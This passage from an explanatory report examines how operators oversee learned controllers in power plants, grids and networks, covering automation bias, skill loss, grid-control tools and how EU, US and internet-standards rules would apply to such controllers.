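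The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A control-room screen that lets operators accept advice with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it could likewise make them less likely to reject wrong advice.

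However, these participants were not operators, and the evidence of automation bias in experts is weaker. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The four that did not report it all used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies that did find it under similar conditions found much weaker effects. Plant operators have expertise and a strong interest in the outcome, so results from online workers probably exaggerate operators' bias. But boiler operators review far more advice than most experimental participants, and they do so for months or years.

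Time pressure could make this worse, though *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports mixed results from earlier experiments. People who were short of time relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

Simulated control rooms come closer to the work of a plant operator. *Understanding Is Key* describes research in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, and their choice between automatic and manual control depended on how much they trusted the automation relative to their confidence in themselves. When faults made the plant too difficult to run by hand, they turned to the automation even though it was unreliable. This habit would be dangerous with a learned controller, because a fault may also create conditions the controller was not trained on.

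Even these experiments often lack experienced operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were split into four groups of 23, each with a different kind of support, and one group's support included AI advice. Most were chemical-engineering students, and their average age was 25. An experiment like this can compare screens and procedures, but it can't show how twenty years of experience, or a year of nearly faultless advice, would change an operator's judgement.

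### Loss of skill

An operator who rarely controls a boiler by hand may struggle to do so when the controller fails. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as cases that suggest people may be unable to diagnose a problem and retake control when automation fails. Neither case involved a learned controller, and accidents alone can't show how much skill people lose or how quickly.

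*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* applies the concern about skill loss to AI, drawing on research into older automation such as aircraft autopilots. Autopilots also improved safety by reducing fatigue, so the effect on skill has to be weighed against that benefit. CIGRE, an international association for power-system engineers, has a working group on machine learning in grid operation. In describing the group's purpose, CIGRE warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of what AI-driven decisions do, but its example comes from financial markets. No published study appears to have measured skill loss among people who supervise a learned controller in a power plant or network control room.

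Operators' lack of recent practice is still a serious concern for fallback plans that rely on people. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people should take back detailed control when a highly automated system develops a fault. This would give the most difficult work to operators with the least recent practice. A plant that relies on such a plan would need to schedule regular manual operation or simulator practice, and accept the cost.

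### Errors that operators add

More human control isn't always safer. A presentation on grid control rooms by Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021), *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, quotes the claim that human error is "often cited" as the main cause of up to 80 per cent of accidents in complex systems. This figure is weak evidence for automation because it wasn't measured in control rooms and leaves out accidents that operators prevented.

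A simple calculation shows when approval is worthwhile. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those that the operator catches, and f the share of good recommendations that the operator rejects. If a wrong action costs B and a good one gains G, approval pays only if

p·d·B > (1 − p)·f·G

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 5 per cent of the good ones. Operator review is then worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong action is more than about 100 times the gain from a good one. If the operator trusts the controller too much and catches only a quarter of the wrong ones, the loss has to be more than about 200 times the gain. A boiler setting that could burst a tube may well meet this threshold, but a slightly inefficient chiller setting probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out the operator's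 time.

Operators may also ignore good advice. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, developed a tool to help its control room choose control energy, the power it buys at short notice to balance supply and demand. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, reports that staff were sceptical and hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it more. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that activates control energy without approval. Operators now check the results regularly.

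The task suits automation because operators rarely have time to compare all the options. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the company uses its on-request reserve first and saves its automatic reserve for critical situations. Swissgrid describes the autopilot as AI but not as reinforcement learning.

Swissgrid (2026) reports that activations of secondary control energy in the first ten months of 2025 were 22 per cent lower than a year earlier, and attributes this only partly to the autopilot. Solar power forecasts had also improved, and the autopilot was still being introduced during the first five months. The case is good evidence that advice can go unused, but the published figures don't show how much of the reduction came from removing the need for approval.

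### Advice in grid control rooms

Other grid companies still leave the decision to human operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help staff make faster, better-informed decisions.

GridOptions at TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, is one of the first AI tools in a transmission control room. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to reconfigure the grid so that lines don't become overloaded. An optimiser, not an RL policy, generates the plans. Operators see several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. Having to compare plans is meant to reduce both over-trust and unjustified rejection. *GridOptions Tool*, written by the tool's developers, reports that the tool's plans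 are significantly better than the operators' known strategies.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include a TenneT employee, are more cautious about the tool as a whole. They want it to estimate its uncertainty, warn operators when it recommends an action that is new to them, and let them enter their own plans for comparison. They argue that it should gain more authority only after it has proved reliable. Koster's master's thesis on TenneT's control room, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), also proposes two-way communication, with an interface that adapts to the urgency of the situation.

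RL can supply this kind of advice quickly. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), an assistant produced recommendations for a simulated grid of 118 substations in less than a second and left the choice to the operator. At that speed, the operator's judgement takes up most of the decision time. Comparable studies of people supervising learned controllers in data-network control rooms appear to be lacking.

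There is also little evidence on whether grid operators catch bad advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure operators' trust and workload when they use a machine-learning assistant in a grid simulation, but it reports a trial with only one pilot participant.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. A company could run such a drill on a boiler simulator, for example, by inserting a recommendation that lowers the oxygen too far and recording how many operators follow it. Repeating the drill every few months would show whether operators become less alert as they get used to good advice.

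## Laws, standards and regulators' guidance

Reliance drills are still a proposal. The closest legal duty is in the European Union's AI Act, which will require that supervisors of a "high-risk" AI system be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. But most learned controllers in power plants and networks probably fall outside that category. Other rules, such as those for American grids and reactors, apply to the facility whatever software runs it.

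### When a controller is a safety component

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

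A recital, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, narrows the first test by excluding systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. The provider, normally the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose.

The second test is harder to apply. A learned controller that drives a boiler's dampers directly could damage the boiler if it failed, so on a plain reading it might meet the test even if the provider sells it only to save coal. But Recital 55 describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A boiler can't run without some control of its dampers, so this wording tends to exclude the controller.

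The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define high-risk AI in critical infrastructure narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and a government has designated the operator a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at one power station and not at another. An operator doesn't have to tell its supplier about the designation, but can ask for a compliant product in its purchasing documents.

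The table applies these tests to three kinds of controller, assuming that the operator is a critical entity.

| Controller | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler optimiser that advises operators | Not high-risk | Its purpose is efficiency, and separate systems protect the boiler |
| Protection relay that uses a trained model to disconnect a generator | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent damage, and the generator can run without it |
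| Congestion controller | Not high-risk | It improves service and doesn't directly protect equipment |

The last result follows the European Commission's examples, which treat network optimisation and load prediction as having no direct safety function. A conventional relay with fixed rules would normally fall outside the Act because it isn't an AI system.

Gas turbine tuning is harder to classify because the Siemens and GE tuners are meant to limit vibration as well as emissions. A tuner isn't intended solely for optimisation if its provider lists protection from vibration among its purposes, but the same software looks much more like an optimiser if the provider describes only lower emissions and leaves protection to the existing controls. A regulator would need to compare the stated purpose with what the tuner does.

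The draft examples also leave some cases unsettled. One high-risk example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown. Another system detects anomalies during grid operation for a human operator to check, but the Commission finds that it has no direct safety function. A third forecasts grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability, but does not consider it high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. Most of the interaction failures described earlier are also linked to harm indirectly.

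This approach also affects how companies design their systems. If they put a learned policy behind a conventional safety filter, the policy has no safety function and the filter may not count as AI, so neither is likely to be classed as high-risk. This design is often sensible, but the filter can still rely on a poor model of the plant, as the reactor governor did.

The draft guidelines are not binding, as their section on general principles states, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them before the Omnibus became law and, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

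### Duties for high-risk controllers

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, reducing them, and testing the system against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds. If the provider of a learned relay chose a limit of one failure to act per 1,000 electrical faults, it would need about 3,000 faults without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the relay meets the limit. Few relays encounter that many faults in service, so most would have to be simulated, and the result would depend on the simulator.

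Article 12 requires the system to record relevant events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the system (deployers) must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The log of a retrained controller would be much more useful if it identified which version of the policy was in use at each moment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the final law requires that supervisors be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of over-reliance, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The deployer must ensure that they have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

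None of this requires a person to approve each action, which would be impossible for a relay that acts within milliseconds. But stopping a relay leaves the generator unprotected unless a backup takes over or the generator also shuts down, so a stop button alone is not a safe way to stop it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI safety components in regulated products, such as some pressure equipment, they apply from 2 August 2028. Machinery, which normally includes gas turbines, is now covered separately. The Commission must add comparable requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

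Therefore, no learned controller has to meet the high-risk duties yet. Providers and deployers of all learned controllers, including boiler optimisers, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### American grids and nuclear plants

The United States has no comparable federal law that sorts industrial AI by risk. In December 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The nonbinding guidance advises infrastructure operators to learn how AI can fail, check that a proposed use justifies its risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms.

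The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and larger power stations. It has addressed AI in real-time grid operation in a white paper, which creates no duties. The mandatory standards mostly regulate results and procedures, so they apply equally to learned and conventional controllers. For example, if a relay disconnects a line unexpectedly, the relay's owner must find out whether it was at fault and, if so, plan a correction. These standards would have little bearing on a boiler optimiser that wastes coal but never disturbs the grid.

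Nuclear regulation puts the burden on the plant's licence holder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appears to have no rule specifically for learned controllers, so its general safety requirements apply. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from systems that inform human decisions to fully autonomous ones. A policy that suggests dates for pump maintenance would be near the bottom, while Lee and colleagues' language model would be at the top if it moved real control rods without an operator. The levels help staff prepare for future applications, but the plan doesn't set requirements for each one.

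In September 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper on AI in nuclear facilities that builds on established safety engineering. They recommend basing the level of scrutiny on the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. For the salt-cooled reactor, this would mean examining the reference governor more closely than the monthly maintenance policy, because the governor acts every hour to keep temperatures within limits. The paper isn't binding, and no joint binding rule appears to have followed it.

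### Networks

The most relevant text for congestion control is *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (RFC 9743), published in 2025 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It replaced guidance from 2007. The IETF asks people who propose a new algorithm to examine whether it prevents congestion collapse, how much delay and loss it causes, and how it shares capacity with copies of itself and with existing algorithms. The tests by Mazilu and colleagues address several of these questions, and Orca's dominance over Cubic in small buffers would be a serious objection to general use.

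The IETF can refuse to publish an algorithm, but it cannot stop a company from running it on its own servers. Learned policies are also harder to standardize, because engineers can implement Cubic from its formula but would need the trained network to reproduce Orca.

The other standards bodies focus on operators' networks. The International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) architecture for machine learning in networks includes a "sandbox" where operators can test a model before it affects live traffic. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, has defined categories of network autonomy. Operators generally don't have to follow either, but EU law requires internet access providers to manage traffic transparently, proportionately and without discrimination, which could restrict a learned routing controller. EU law does not regulate how a video company's servers set their sending rates, and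 no major telecoms regulator appears to require approval of a new congestion controller.

### Proof, reports and retraining

The table compares the main texts. It leaves out the CISA guidance and the joint nuclear paper because both are purely advisory.

| Rules | Who has to show that the controller is safe | Who has to report a failure | Does retraining count as a new system? |
|---|---|---|---|
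| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Provider, unless equivalent rules apply | Only if it is a substantial modification |
| NERC standards | No separate proof for the controller; the company must meet the standards | Grid or plant company, above set thresholds | No, but it may count as a software change |
| US nuclear rules | Licence holder | Licence holder | Licence holder assesses whether the change needs approval |
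| IETF guidance | People proposing the algorithm | Nobody | No specific rule |

For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the provider normally assesses its own system. The provider is well placed to do this because it knows the reward and the training data, but nobody independent has to check the evidence before the system enters service.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A 16-hour blackout is certainly serious, but it is less clear that it is irreversible, so the two-day deadline may not apply.

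That deadline may rarely matter in the energy sector. Under Article 73, a provider already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report incidents involving Annex III systems only if they breach fundamental rights. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission would apply this exemption to sectors covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. A power company would then report under the rules for its sector. But the exemption depends on the provider's duties, not the power company's, and the sector's rules may not bind the software company that supplied the controller. The final guidance needs to specify whether the power company or its supplier must report.

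American grid rules can leave repeated small failures unreported. NERC's event-reporting standard sets the threshold for a sudden loss of generation at 2,000 megawatts in the large eastern and western grids, so a learned controller could repeatedly shut down a single 600-megawatt unit without reaching it. Nuclear reactor operators, by contrast, must report unplanned automatic shutdowns to the NRC regardless of size, which gives that regulator much better information about small failures.

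Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation. A company that retrains a controller every day, as BCOOLER's engineers did with its model, should therefore keep a copy of the version involved in the incident, because investigators may otherwise examine a different one.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Suppose the provider of a learned relay stated from the start that it would retrain the relay every three months on new fault records and release only versions that passed the same test of 3,000 simulated faults. Retraining within that plan probably wouldn't require a new assessment,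 but adding a sensor or using the relay on a different kind of generator might.

Recital 128 of the EU AI Act accepts automatic adaptation after a system enters service, but the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must predict the resulting changes. This seems a reasonable compromise, but only if the planned tests are strong enough. A provider who relies on a proof for the first version should plan to repeat the proof for every later version.

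High-risk controllers already on the market before the new dates are also exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, the exemption extends to later units of the same model if the provider lawfully sold one unit before the deadline. This could discourage useful retraining, because a provider can keep the exemption by leaving an old policy unchanged as the equipment wears, but has to consider whether a retrained policy is a significant design change. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

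Under American rules, retraining a controller counts as a change to the plant. At the largest generating sites, NERC's cybersecurity standards require staff to authorise and document certain software changes and check that security controls still work. That check would catch an unauthorised control policy, but not an authorised one that runs the boiler badly. At a nuclear plant, the licence holder must consider safety, including whether the change would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. This is a better test, but it is hard to apply to a policy whose rare failures nobody has measured. The NRC is revising many of its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, so the details may change.

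### Stricter rules or existing ones

There is a strong case for relying on existing rules for a single plant with good protection. The owner is already responsible for safe operation and can't avoid a rule based on results by calling a controller an optimiser. Conventional automation caused the AWS outage and contributed to the Iberian blackout, so a rule for AI alone would miss similar faults in ordinary software. Such a rule might also lead a company to keep a worse conventional controller to avoid the paperwork.

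However, the blackout doesn't show that existing rules were enough. ENTSO-E's panel found protection settings that diverged from those rules, which is a reason to improve enforcement as well as the rules. Rules based on results also work badly when the damage is slow or below the reporting threshold. A controller that wears out boiler tubes over several years may never cause a reportable event, and a congestion controller that slows other companies' traffic may cause no event.

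Supporters of stricter rules could propose classifying every controller with direct authority as high-risk. This would cover more of the dangerous cases, but also many cooling systems and packet senders whose failures do little harm. It would also leave out DeepThermal, which only advises operators but could still damage a boiler if they followed its advice without question.

Narrower duties would address the gaps more directly. Regulators could require a power company to record each new version of a learned controller, retest it before use, and report every time the protection system or fallback intervenes. They would then learn about failures that never became accidents, and would no longer depend on results selected by suppliers. The cost should be modest for a plant that already logs its equipment. For congestion control, the company running the senders can't see most of the harm, so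 a useful rule would also require tests against other companies' controllers before large-scale use.
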